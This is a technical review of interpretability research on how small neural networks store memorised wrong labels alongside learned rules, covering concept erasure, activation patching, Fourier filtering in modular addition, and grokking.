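That difference affects every other feature in the layer. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) gives a formula in which a feature whose direction has a cosine of $\rho$ with a removed direction keeps only $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ of its length. If we extend this to several directions, a feature pointing in a random direction would typically lose about 0.2% of its length in the random control, but about 12% when 60 dimensions are removed. This general loss could cause some of the harm to memorised answers.

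The usual control removes as many random directions as the erasure does. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used this control in *Amnesic Probing*, where they erased grammatical information from BERT, an early Google language model, to see whether BERT needed that information to predict words. The control can overturn a result. When Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of these experiments in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, random removal did more damage than targeted removal in two of them. But those two experiments used more than 760 projections in a 768-dimensional space, which left hardly anything intact.

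Their third experiment is closer to the bridge-entity case because it removed about a third of the dimensions. Erasing information about broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered BERT's accuracy from 94% to 73%, while removing random dimensions lowered it only to 90%. Removing the same number of random dimensions as in the bridge-entity edit might therefore have done little harm to the two-hop network too. But BERT is a far larger model, and the edit came just before its output, so the comparison is only suggestive. The control would also need several random draws, because *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) reports that results with random directions vary enough for a single draw to mislead.

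An erasure that beats a random control can still remove too much. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also tried mean projection, which removes only one direction per class, or 12 for the parts of speech. Mean projection hid the parts of speech from a probe at least as well as the iterative method did, but BERT's accuracy fell by 7 points instead of 21. Most of the damage from the iterative method was therefore not needed to hide the parts of speech.

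Projection is also likely to remove correlated information. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) explains that when two properties go together in the data, a probe for one also uses directions that encode the other, so projection removes both. This risk is somewhat smaller in the two-hop task. If each person in the first group has a link to all 20 possible bridge entities, as the totals suggest, then knowing that a question is about Adam does not help to predict the bridge entity, and a probe for the bridge entity would probably not use the directions that encode Adam.

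The design gives no such protection to features that identify a single memorised question. Each question has only one bridge entity, so anything that identifies the question also predicts the entity. If the probes were trained on mislabelled questions, the erasure may have deleted part of the memory. An experimenter could avoid this by fitting the probes only on correctly labelled questions and then applying the projection to mislabelled ones. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proposes another option, a projection that removes one property while preserving the linear relation between the activations and a second property. Here it could remove the bridge entity and preserve the names and relations in the question.

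Projection can also remove too little. After Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from word representations, a linear classifier did no better than chance, but a small non-linear network still recovered it with 85% accuracy. The later layers of a transformer are also non-linear, so they may be able to use a bridge entity that a linear probe can't find. The measured dependence on the bridge entity would then be too small.

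Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, scored such edits on how fully they change the target property (completeness) and how well they leave another property unchanged (selectivity). In BERT's last layer, iterative nullspace projection, which erases the property, scored 0.33 on completeness and 0.78 on selectivity. A method that used the same classifiers to replace a property with its opposite, such as singular with plural, scored 1.00 and 0.72. Canby and colleagues suspect that erasure does badly because no real input corresponds to the erased state. For example, a noun is always either singular or plural, just as Adam always has a particular mentor.

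Replacing Drew with another mentor would therefore be a better test than erasing him. On a new question, the network should output the other mentor's crush. On a memorised question, the wrong answer should weaken if the network reuses the bridge entity and stay the same if it doesn't.

### Patches that act through a dormant pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that patching a single direction can also mislead, because the patch can change the answer through a pathway that the network does not normally use.

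The toy network has one input, $x$, and three hidden neurons with activations $(x, 0, x)$. The output is the third activation plus twice the second, which equals $x$. Only the third neuron both follows the input and affects the output. The first follows the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

Suppose an experimenter patches the direction that gives equal weight to the first two neurons. The network receives $x = 1$, and the patch comes from a run with $x = 5$. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third neuron would have produced the same output, but this patch leaves the third neuron unchanged. It activates the second neuron because the first neuron's activation differs between the two runs.

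Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". They patched one MLP layer between versions of a sentence with the names in a different order. Patching the whole layer increased the model's preference for the right name by 8%. Patching one direction within that layer, which they had found by searching for a large effect, cut the preference by 46.7%. After they removed the part of this direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output, patching it cut the preference by only 13.5%.

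Makelov and colleagues concede that the layer might contain two active pathways that normally cancel out, rather than a dormant one. They consider this less likely, partly because they found similar directions even with random MLP weights. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, note that other researchers dispute the dormant-pathway reading. They give a more general account, proving that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole if the rest pushes the answer the other way, and a search that rewards large effects will tend to select such parts.

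Removing a direction by projection can also produce the illusion. Removing the same direction from the toy network when $x = 4$ changes the activations from (4, 0, 4) to (2, −2, 4), and the output falls from 4 to 0. The third neuron still holds the answer, although the drop makes it look as if the direction carried it. Makelov and colleagues found a similar problem with edits that subtract a projection from MLP activations to change a fact the model recalls. These edits had almost no effect without the part that cannot influence the MLP's output.

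The bridge-entity erasure is less exposed to this problem because its directions come from probes that predict the bridge entity, rather than from a search for directions that change the answer. The second neuron in the toy network never varies, so a probe for $x$ would gain nothing by giving it weight. The erasure also edits the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the illusion less likely because no earlier signal at the same position can bypass the edit. In GPT-2 small, they found that patching one direction in the stream cut the preference for the right name by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average. The cut was still 127.5% after they removed the part of the direction that the most relevant later attention heads cannot read.

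The small size of the controls is a bigger weakness than the illusion. In GPT-2 small, the patch pushed the model towards one particular name, which random damage would rarely do. The erasure only had to make an answer less likely, which almost any large enough disturbance can do.

### Distributed storage or a look-up table

Du and colleagues argue that the network's storage of memorised answers is distributed, with each part of the question and each intermediate result adding some support for the memorised answer. Memorised answers could also depend on the bridge entity if the network stored them in a look-up table that used the entity as part of its key. Du and colleagues reason that a look-up should fail badly if any part of the key is missing, while distributed storage should only weaken.

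Ablating attention heads, by forcing every token to attend only to itself, showed that four heads mattered most in the two-hop network. For the question about Adam, a head in layer 0 attends to "Adam", two in layer 1 attend to "mentor", and one in layer 2 attends to "crush". This order follows the steps of the reasoning and fits the strong effect of the erasure at layer 2, where the network would be combining Drew with the second relation.

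Ablating any of these heads sharply reduced the faithfulness score for correct answers to new questions, but reduced the score for memorised answers less. Du and colleagues ablated the two layer-1 heads together because each can stand in for the other.

In the addition network, two heads in the first layer attend to the thousands digits of the two numbers and two attend to the hundreds digits. Ablating the thousands heads badly damaged correct answers and did less harm to memorised ones. Ablating the hundreds heads did about the same harm to memorised answers but barely affected correct ones. This makes sense because the hundreds digits affect the true first digit only through a carry, while a memorised label belongs to the whole pair of numbers.

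These results are hard to explain with a lookup table that requires an exact match, but a table that can match incomplete inputs could produce the same pattern on addition problems. Without their thousands digits, the two numbers still have six digits between them, which allow a million combinations. Only about 4% of the 40,000 training sums would share all six digits with another training sum, so the remaining digits nearly always identify the right entry.

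The two-hop task is a better test because a question with a missing part is ambiguous. Without the first relation, "Adam" and "crush" fit 20 different questions, and usually only one or two of them have a memorised wrong answer. These two parts alone would not be enough to find the right entry in a table. Disabling the heads that attend to the first relation nevertheless affected the memorised answers less than the correct ones. Distributed storage would explain this, but so would another route for the first relation through heads that Du and colleagues left intact.

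The choice of heads may also exaggerate the contrast. All four heads in the two-hop network are used in steps of the reasoning, so ablating them should hurt reasoning most. Heads used only for memorised answers may lie elsewhere in the larger memorisation circuit, and ablating those might impair recall far more.

Memorised answers partly survived when a reasoning step broke down, which also limits the reuse account. If these answers depended entirely on the bridge entity, they should have failed along with the correct ones. The network more likely uses the bridge entity as one cue among several and takes the others directly from the wording of the question.

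## Recovering the rule of modular arithmetic under heavy label noise

Liu and Lu trained networks on modular addition with 80% of the labels wrong, a far larger share than Du and colleagues used. Even networks wide enough to fit every label did badly on new questions, as the overwriting account would predict. But when Liu and Lu deleted all but one wave-like component of each neuron's weights, the networks answered new questions almost perfectly.

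This experiment edits weights rather than activations, so the change applies to every input. It can show that the weights contain enough to compute the rule, but not whether the unedited network computes it on a given input. Other evidence bears on that question.

### The task and the network

Addition modulo 113 keeps only the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Both inputs run from 0 to 112, which makes 12,769 possible questions. Liu and Lu used half of them for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing. To corrupt a label, they replaced it with one of the 112 wrong answers, chosen at random.

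With 80% noise, about 5,100 of the 6,400 training questions have wrong labels and about 1,300 have true ones. The task is still learnable because the wrong labels are spread over many different answers. About 56 training questions share any given true answer. About 11 of these are labelled correctly, while the other 45 have labels scattered over 112 alternatives, an average of less than one each. The true answer is therefore by far the most common label in the group.

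The network has a single hidden layer, with between 17 and 4,097 neurons. Each neuron $m$ has three lists of 113 weights: $u_m$ for the first input, $v_m$ for the second and $w_m$ for the possible answers. The logit of answer $c$ to the question $a + b$ is

$$f_c(a,b) = \sum_m w_m[c]\;\phi\big(u_m[a] + v_m[b]\big) + \mu_c$$

where $\mu_c$ is a constant and $\phi$ is the activation function. In most of the experiments $\phi$ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The networks trained for 200,000 passes through the data.

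### Why periodic weights can add

Remainders repeat in a cycle, like hours on a clock, so waves are a natural way to represent them. In the cosine solution, all three of a neuron's lists are waves with the same frequency $\omega$:

$$u[a] = \lambda\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi\omega a}{113} + \varphi_a\right),\quad v[b] = \lambda\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi\omega b}{113} + \varphi_b\right),\quad w[c] = \lambda\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi\omega c}{113} + \varphi_c\right)$$

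The phases, which set where each wave starts, must satisfy $\varphi_a + \varphi_b = \varphi_c$.

The algebra is simplest when the activation function squares its input. Write $A$, $B$ and $C$ for the three angles in the formulas. The neuron then contributes $(\cos A + \cos B)^2 \cos C$ to the logit of $c$, up to a constant factor. Expanding this gives several terms, one of which is $\tfrac12\cos(A + B - C)$. The phase condition removes the phases from that term and leaves

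$$\tfrac12\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi\omega(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

which is largest when $c$ is the correct remainder. The other terms keep their phases. If these vary at random from neuron to neuron, the other terms average out over a wide layer.

A single frequency hardly separates the right answer from its neighbours. At $\omega = 1$, the cosine is 1 for the right answer and 0.998 for the next number up. But the cosines for all 56 frequencies add up to 56 for the right answer and −0.5 for every wrong one.

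*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) proves that a squaring network with at least 448 neurons must consist of the kind of neurons in this solution, and use every frequency, if it maximises the gap between the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer over all 12,769 correctly labelled questions. Liu and Lu know of no exact solution for ReLU. But Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* that cosine weights with this phase condition also work with ReLU, with a probability of error that goes to zero as the layer gets wider.

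### Filtering the weights by frequency

Networks trained on clean data also develop roughly periodic weights. Liu and Lu therefore guessed that in a network trained on noisy labels, the strongest wave in each neuron's weights carries the rule and the remainder stores the wrong labels. Their frequency filter is based on this guess.

1. For each neuron, take the Fourier transform of the output weights $w_m$, which splits the list into waves of different frequencies and gives the strength of each.
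2. Find the strongest frequency.
3. Extract the wave at that frequency from $w_m$, and the waves at the same frequency from $u_m$ and $v_m$.
4. Build one network from these waves and a second from everything left over. Both have as many neurons as the original and the same constants $\mu_c$.

The first network reached near-perfect test accuracy even after training with 80% wrong labels. The second mostly kept the memorised labels and contributed little to accuracy on new questions. The filter also raised test accuracy in networks trained on modular subtraction, squaring networks and, to a lesser extent, networks trained without wrong labels.

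Liu and Lu tried a rougher version on a transformer trained on modular addition with noisy labels. They kept only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output layer and changed nothing else. Test accuracy rose from 76.8% to 87.8%, while the share of wrong labels the network reproduced fell from 100% to 36.8%. This separated the rule from the memorised labels less cleanly than the earlier method did.

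The outputs of the two filtered networks do not sum to the original network's output. Suppose a neuron receives 3 from its dominant wave and −2 from the remainder. ReLU then outputs 1 in the original network, but 3 and 0 in the filtered networks. The original also multiplies the combined activation by the combined output weights, which creates cross terms that neither filtered network contains. A logit therefore does not divide into a share from the rule and a share from memory. The experiment shows that each part can do its job alone, but not how much of the original network's behaviour depends on their interaction.

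### Whether the rule comes from training or from the filter

The filter turns every neuron into a set of pure waves because the cosine solution is already known to consist of pure waves, so some of the accuracy might come from the filter instead of from training.

The phases are evidence against this. The filter turns the weights into pure waves but leaves their phases as training set them, and pure waves with unrelated phases cannot perform addition. Liu and Lu found that $\varphi_a + \varphi_b \approx \varphi_c$ in networks trained on addition and $\varphi_a - \varphi_b \approx \varphi_c$ in networks trained on subtraction. The filter is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from training. These phase relations hold less closely as the share of wrong labels rises.

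They also report that every frequency appears in at least one neuron when the layer has 513 or more neurons. This adds little, because 513 neurons with randomly chosen frequencies would cover all 56 frequencies more than 99% of the time.

Liu and Lu also ran a check that needs no Fourier analysis. After training, they replaced ReLU with either squaring or a reversed ReLU, which turns positive numbers into 0 and flips the sign of negative ones, without changing any weights. Test accuracy stayed the same or improved, and accuracy on the wrong labels fell.

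Simple algebra helps to explain why. ReLU is the sum of a symmetric part and a linear part, and reversing it only changes the sign of the second:

$$\text{ReLU}(x) = \tfrac12|x| + \tfrac12 x, \qquad \text{reversed ReLU}(x) = \tfrac12|x| - \tfrac12 x$$

The linear part can only add a score that depends on $a$ to one that depends on $b$, and modular addition requires more than that. Wang and colleagues found that a network with a purely linear activation could hardly learn even its training set. The rule can therefore still work after the swap if it relies on the symmetric part, while the memorised labels evidently depend on the original combination of the two parts. This is good evidence that training put the rule into the weights, because the reversed ReLU contains no information about waves or frequencies.

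Liu and Lu do not report running their filter on an untrained network or on one trained only on random labels. The closest control is in Swaroop's *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026), which describes a similar experiment on addition modulo 97 with 256 ReLU neurons. Swaroop replaced each neuron's weights with ideal waves, keeping only the trained neuron's frequency and phases. With 30% of labels wrong, the original networks answered 0.40% of new questions correctly and the rebuilt ones 95.8%, averaged over 15 runs. The same procedure applied to random weights gave about 1 in 97 correct, which is chance. So even this method, which imposes more of the solution than the filter does, cannot produce the rule from random weights.

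However, rebuilding a network can produce the rule from very little information. In three runs on clean labels, Swaroop rebuilt networks as they were when they first reached 99% training accuracy. None of their neurons yet passed the test for periodic weights, and the three lists of weights shared a dominant frequency in only 16% of neurons. The original networks got almost every new question wrong, but the rebuilt versions scored 85%. High accuracy after rebuilding therefore shows that the weights contain information about the rule, perhaps only a faint regularity across hundreds of neurons, but not that the original network was already computing the right answers internally.

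### Separating the behaviours by neuron

Liu and Lu also looked for a method that doesn't depend on knowing the solution. They ranked the neurons by a score and tried to divide them into one group for the rule and another for the wrong labels.

One of their scores, the inverse participation ratio, measures how periodic a neuron is. If $\tilde w_k$ is the strength of frequency $k$ in its output weights, then

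$$\text{IPR} = \frac{\sum_k |\tilde w_k|^4}{\left(\sum_k |\tilde w_k|^2\right)^2}$$

The ratio is high when one frequency dominates, and falls to 1/113 when all are equally strong. The other score, neuron strength, is an estimate of the most that a neuron could add to any logit:

$$\text{Str} = \max|w|\;\cdot\;\phi\big(\max|u| + \max|v|\big)$$

Using strength does not require assuming that the weights are periodic, so it also works for modular multiplication, where they are not periodic in the ordinary order of the numbers.

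Liu and Lu found the group for the rule by adding neurons from the top of the ranking and stopping at the number that gave the best validation accuracy. They found the group for memorisation by adding neurons from the bottom until the group fitted the wrong labels. The neurons that contributed most to generalisation tended to be strong, and in addition and subtraction the strong neurons were also the periodic ones. The two groups did not overlap in wide enough networks. The group for the rule shrank as the noise increased.

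Keeping only that group improved accuracy on new questions, particularly when few labels were wrong. The frequency filter improved it much more, even though it used no answers and the selection used the true answers to about 2,550 validation questions. Filtering the selected neurons raised accuracy further, but it stayed well below the accuracy from filtering the whole network.

Liu and Lu conclude that the rule is spread across neurons that also store wrong labels. Selecting whole neurons can only keep or discard both together. The cosine solution also needs many neurons for its unwanted terms to average out. In networks that Swaroop built from perfect cosine weights for addition modulo 97, accuracy was 37% with 64 neurons, 75% with 128 and 98% with 256. Discarding neurons can therefore lower accuracy even if the remaining neurons store no wrong labels. Two groups of neurons that don't overlap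 also need not be specialised, because each group is large enough for one job but its neurons may contribute to both.

An earlier study, *To grok or not to grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023), found a much cleaner division between memorising and generalising neurons. Doshi and colleagues trained a network of 500 neurons with a quadratic activation function on addition modulo 97, with 35% of the training labels replaced at random. The network fitted nearly all the wrong labels and also scored close to 100% on new questions. Some of its neurons were periodic and the others were not. Removing neurons one at a time, starting with the least periodic, lowered accuracy on the wrong labels while accuracy on new questions stayed high. Removing the most periodic first lowered accuracy on new questions, but the network still reproduced the wrong labels.

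The second result is evidence against the reuse account for this network, because the memorised answers did not depend on the neurons that compute the rule. In the two-hop network of Du and colleagues, however, erasing an intermediate step weakened the memorised answers. The difference may come from depth, since the modular arithmetic network has only one hidden layer, so no later layer could build a memorised answer from the rule's results.

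The network seems to use its two groups of neurons together instead of switching between them. Doshi and colleagues plotted the logits for four mislabelled training questions and found two peaks, one at the wrong label and a lower one at the true answer, so the network gave the memorised answer. This fits the override account, except that the network adds the support for both answers in a single sum instead of replacing one answer with the other in a later layer. Another network, trained with some weight decay, had learned only some of the wrong labels. Removing its periodic neurons made it reproduce more of them, which suggests that the rule had been outweighing memories already stored in the other neurons.

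Loss measurements by Doshi and colleagues show that, without weight decay, the non-periodic neurons also help to cancel the unwanted terms of the cosine solution. This effect does not show up in accuracy, which depends only on which logit is largest. The two groups are therefore not fully independent, although the paper describes them as "distinct and independent sub-networks".

The two studies differ in activation function, loss and amount of noise, so it is hard to say why one found a clean division and the other didn't. Pruning also had to achieve different things in each. The network of Doshi and colleagues already answered new questions almost perfectly, so its periodic neurons only had to keep doing so after the other neurons were removed. In Liu and Lu's study, at 80% noise, pruning had to restore an ability that no longer showed in the output.

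### Width and weight decay

In these experiments, a wider network can store more exceptions, and weight decay reduces how many it can store. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the training loss. A periodic neuron helps with many questions at once, while a stored exception helps with only one.

Wang and colleagues show the range of outcomes on addition modulo 113, with 80% of all questions in the training set and 10% of those labels corrupted:

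| Weight decay | True training labels | Wrong training labels | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fitted | Fitted | About 0% correct |
| 0.0001 | Fitted | Fitted | Almost 100% correct |
| 0.0005 | Fitted | Ignored | Mostly correct |
| 0.001 | Training fails | Training fails | Training fails |

With the third setting, the network in effect corrects its training data. Doshi and colleagues saw the same result at 35% label noise. With strong weight decay, training accuracy was about 65%, test accuracy was 100%, and the non-periodic neurons had almost disappeared. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that even on clean data, weight decay prunes residual noise from the weights and sharpens their periodic pattern.

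How much weight decay a network needs depends on the rest of the set-up. Doshi and colleagues' squaring network generalised without any, unlike the network in the first row of the table. They trained it with squared error, and found that the cross-entropy loss used in the other studies requires much more regularisation.

Liu and Lu found double descent with every optimiser and activation function they report. Stronger weight decay moves the point of worst test accuracy to larger widths, because a network with restricted weights needs more neurons to store the same exceptions.

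Beyond that point, ReLU networks kept improving with width, but squaring networks and GELU networks (GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU) stopped improving. Doshi and colleagues had seen a similar contrast at lower noise, where going from 500 to 5,000 neurons greatly improved their ReLU networks but made the squaring ones slightly worse. The frequency filter improved squaring networks beyond the level they had reached through width alone, so they too contained more of the rule than their output showed.

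Widening the network doesn't help if its architecture prevents it from memorising the wrong labels. When Liu and Lu forced the two lists of input weights to be identical, the network had to give the same answer to 5 + 7 and 7 + 5. It could not fit different wrong labels for the two at any width, and its test accuracy varied irregularly with width. When they gave both sums in such a pair the same wrong label, the network could memorise all the wrong labels and again improved with size.

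### The early lead of the wrong labels

In modular addition, Liu and Lu found that the wrong labels had a slight early lead with three optimisers. The gap was larger when fewer labels were wrong.

In a later paper with both of them as co-authors, Wang and colleagues trace the effect to the structure of the addition table. Early in training, an example's loss falls faster if other examples share both its label and one of its inputs, because an update for one then helps the other. Correctly labelled examples never support each other in this way. If the first number is 5, only one second number gives the answer 12. A random label can match by chance. For noise level $\alpha$ and modulus $P$, and with the full table as training set, the average number of matching examples is

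$$\text{wrong label: } 2\left(1 - \tfrac1P\right), \qquad \text{true label: } 2\alpha\left(1 - \tfrac1P\right)$$

At 10% noise, a mislabelled example has about 2 such partners and a correctly labelled one about 0.2. At 80% noise the numbers are about 2 and 1.6, which explains why the gap narrows as noise increases.

Liu and Lu argue that the effect is more general because they also saw it on MNIST, but chance matches are a simpler explanation for their figures there. With 5% wrong labels, the network matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and 2.86% of the true ones after one pass through the data. If it also gave the true answer for 2.86% of the mislabelled images, it was wrong on the other 97.14%. A wrong label chosen at random from nine would match one in nine of those wrong answers, or 10.8% of the mislabelled images. After the second pass, the network matched 46.29% of the true labels. The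 same calculation then predicts that it would match 6.0% of the wrong ones, and the reported figure is 6.47%. The results for 20% noise agree just as closely, so the MNIST network need not have memorised anything by then. In the modular task, chance matches could account for less than 1% accuracy, too little to explain the lead there.

Other work on MNIST also gives little reason to expect early memorisation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Label-Noise Memorization in ReLU MLPs* (Kaltampanidis, Pechenizkiy and Pinson) suggests that wrong labels at first slow the growth of the first-layer weights but largely preserve their direction. Clean and mislabelled examples start to pull the weights in different directions only later.

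## Networks that memorise first and generalise later

A network can also memorise correct labels. In grokking, a network first memorises its training set, does badly on new questions for a long time, and then learns to answer them almost perfectly.

Measurements inside such networks show the rule forming well before test accuracy rises, so the rule and the memorised answers exist side by side for much of training. With clean labels this doesn't last, because once the rule fits the training set, the network can lose its memorised answers without fitting the data any worse. If some labels are wrong, the network still has to memorise those to fit them.

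### The discovery of grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables of operations such as division modulo 97. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it could learn the table's structure only from the training entries. In one run, a network trained on half of the table reached nearly 100% accuracy on that half within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half hardly improved for 100,000 steps and took nearly a million steps to reach the same level.

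The delay before networks generalise depends on the amount of training data. When networks learned to combine permutations of five objects from 25–30% of the full table, removing one percentage point of the table from the training set increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With much larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose almost together. Weight decay more than halved the amount of data the networks needed to generalise. However, the million-step run used no weight decay, which is a problem for the main explanation of grokking.

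### Measuring the rule before it shows in the answers

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the possible questions, or about 3,800. The network soon answered all of these correctly, but took around 10,000 passes through the data to generalise to the rest.

They first worked out how the finished network adds. Like Liu and Lu's networks, it uses waves that peak at the correct remainder, but it relies on only five frequencies.

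Ablation confirmed that the network uses these waves. The output layer reads them from ten directions in the MLP's activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only these directions halved the loss. Removing only these directions raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

Nanda and colleagues then looked back through training with two progress measures. A progress measure is a number that changes gradually as a mechanism forms, before the behaviour itself changes. Leaving aside a constant, they split the logits into the waves at the five key frequencies and everything else:

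$$f_c(a,b) = f_c^{\text{key}}(a,b) + f_c^{\text{rest}}(a,b)$$

Restricted loss is the loss when only the Fourier terms at the key frequencies are kept, so it falls as the rule forms. Excluded loss is the loss on the training set when those terms are removed. Memorised answers are unrelated facts, so they should be spread over all 12,769 terms of the Fourier transform, and the key frequencies account for only 40 of those terms. Removing the 40 should therefore barely affect memorised answers but ruin answers that come from the rule.

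| Phase | Passes through the data | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | High |
| Clean-up | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

In the middle phase, the network's answers on the training set come to depend on the rule, although its test loss has not yet moved. The rule also contributes to the logits on new questions, but the memorising components add more or less arbitrary amounts that outweigh it. Test accuracy rises only when weight decay removes these components. Until then, the rule is present despite poor test accuracy, as in the noisy networks that Liu and Lu filtered. Here the filter acts on the outputs instead of the weights, so the rule's part and the memorised part do add up to the original logits.

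The rise in excluded loss also shows that the memorised part starts to weaken during circuit formation, long before the clean-up. On its own, that part fits the training labels less and less well. The clean-up then mostly removes the interference it still causes on new questions.

Both measures depend on knowing the solution in advance. Nanda and colleagues took the five frequencies from the finished network, and they say the measures can't predict when a network will generalise. The split between rule and memory is also imperfect. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) used a similar split in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* and warn that it overstates the rule's contribution. On training questions, memory and rule both raise the logit of the correct answer, so the split attributes some of memory's contribution to the waves.

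### Why the rule displaces the memory

Varma and colleagues explain the order of events by how much weight each solution needs. Their networks minimise

$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the size of all the weights taken together and $\alpha$ sets the strength of weight decay. Even when every training answer is right, larger logits still reduce the first term because they make the network more confident. Larger weights produce larger logits but increase the second term. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from small weights, and training can lower the total loss by shifting weight from an inefficient circuit to an efficient one.

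Every added training example makes memorising more expensive. The rule already gives the right answer to a new example, so its cost stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that memorising one example costs 1 unit of squared weight and the rule costs 1,200 units in total. With 500 examples, memorising is cheaper, at 500 units. With 3,800, it costs 3,800 units, more than three times as much as the rule. The critical dataset size is the point where the costs are equal. If $c$ is the cost per memorised example and $G$ the cost of the rule, then

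$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\,c\,D_{\text{crit}} = \frac{\alpha}{2}\,G \quad\Rightarrow\quad D_{\text{crit}} = \frac{G}{c}$$

which is 1,200 examples here. The cost of memorising need not rise in a straight line, as long as it rises. Because $\alpha$ cancels, stronger weight decay should speed up the change without moving the critical size.

The delay occurs only if the rule needs smaller weights than memorisation and the network learns it more slowly. Varma and colleagues tested this in a toy simulation where training divides weight between two fixed look-up tables, one for each solution. The simulation showed grokking when the rule needed smaller weights but was slower to learn. When both solutions were equally fast to learn, test loss fell along with training loss, and when the rule needed larger weights, test loss never fell.

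The theory leaves open whether any of the memory survives. In a ReLU network with $\kappa$ layers and no constant terms, multiplying every weight by $s$ multiplies the output by $s^\kappa$. Scaling a circuit's output to $w$ times its normal size therefore costs $w^{2/\kappa}P^2$, where $P$ is the size of its weights at normal output. If $\kappa$ is 2 or more, the total cost is lowest when the cheaper circuit does everything. If $\kappa$ is below 2, the first small contribution from each circuit is very cheap, so the best solution keeps both, in proportion to

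$$w \propto P^{-2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}$$

The simulation used $\kappa = 1.2$ and gave the memorising circuit twice the weight size of the rule. The exponent is then −3, so at the optimum the rule produces eight times as much output as the memorising circuit. A real transformer has no obvious value of $\kappa$, and only an experiment can show whether it keeps a mixture of the two.

### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

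Varma and colleagues tested the theory on one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113. They measured separately how large the weights had to be to memorise and to use the rule. Networks trained on random labels can only memorise, and as the dataset grew they needed larger weights to produce the same logits. Networks that relied almost entirely on the rule needed equally large weights whatever the size of the dataset. Results varied a lot with the random starting point, and some memorising networks produced the same logits with smaller weights than some networks that used the rule.

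The theory also predicts that a network that has generalised can lose the rule if it continues training on fewer examples than the critical size, because memorising then becomes more efficient. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full table of 12,769 questions, then continued on subsets of between 390 and 1,494. On the smallest subsets, accuracy on the questions left out fell from 100% to nearly zero, which they call ungrokking. Across subset sizes, the drop in accuracy was sharp and came at almost the same size for every strength of weight decay, as the cancellation of $\alpha$ predicts. Other modular and permutation tasks gave similar results.

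In ungrokking, memorising does displace a rule, as the overwriting account holds. But no label in these experiments contradicted the rule. The network lost the rule because it could memorise a few hundred examples with smaller weights than the rule required.

Semi-grokking is a late rise to middling test accuracy. A lasting mixture of rule and memory would produce it near the critical size. In 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training examples, at least six ended in semi-grokking, one of them at 83% accuracy. Many others stayed at a middling level for millions of passes before generalising fully, so some of the six might have too with more training. These runs suggest that a mixture can last a very long time, but they're weaker evidence that it can be permanent.

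Varma and colleagues also show that the critical dataset size varies with a network's starting weights. Networks that started from random weights needed around 2,000 examples to reach about 70% test accuracy, while those that started from a network that already had the rule needed only 800 to 1,000. They conclude that the concept of a single critical size is oversimplified, because the starting point affects which version of each circuit a network finds.

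The largest gap in the explanation is that it doesn't cover networks that grok without weight decay, as in the million-step run of Power and colleagues. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself also pushes networks towards efficient circuits, but more weakly than weight decay does. That would fit the longer delays at low weight decay, but they did not test it.

### Patching during grokking on two-hop facts

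Most of the evidence from modular addition comes from filtering outputs and measuring weights. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) patched activations at checkpoints throughout grokking. (Wang here is not the Wang of *Probability-Signature Dynamics*.) Their task resembled Du and colleagues' two-hop questions, but with correct labels. For example, given "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", an eight-layer transformer had to complete "Barack's wife was born in". The actual facts linked 2,000 invented entities through 200 relations.

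The network fitted its training set after about 14,000 steps. Up to that point, it had never answered more than 9.2% of new questions correctly. It came close to 100% on new questions after roughly 50 times as many steps.

Wang and colleagues used a form of noising called causal tracing. They corrupted each question by changing one word, then made the patch at that word's position. The score is the share of 300 training questions on which the patch changed the network's top answer.

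After grokking, the network splits the computation at layer 5. The lower layers look up the first fact and store the bridge entity, Michelle, at the position of the first relation. They also carry the second relation forward at its own position. The upper layers use Michelle and the second relation to look up the second fact.

Before grokking, as soon as the network had fitted its training set, the logit lens clearly showed the bridge entity at layer 5, but replacing that activation had very little effect on the answer. During grokking, the effect grew greatly and the second relation became readable at layer 5. Wang and colleagues conclude that the network at first linked the whole question directly to its answer, and that it mainly developed the second step during grokking.

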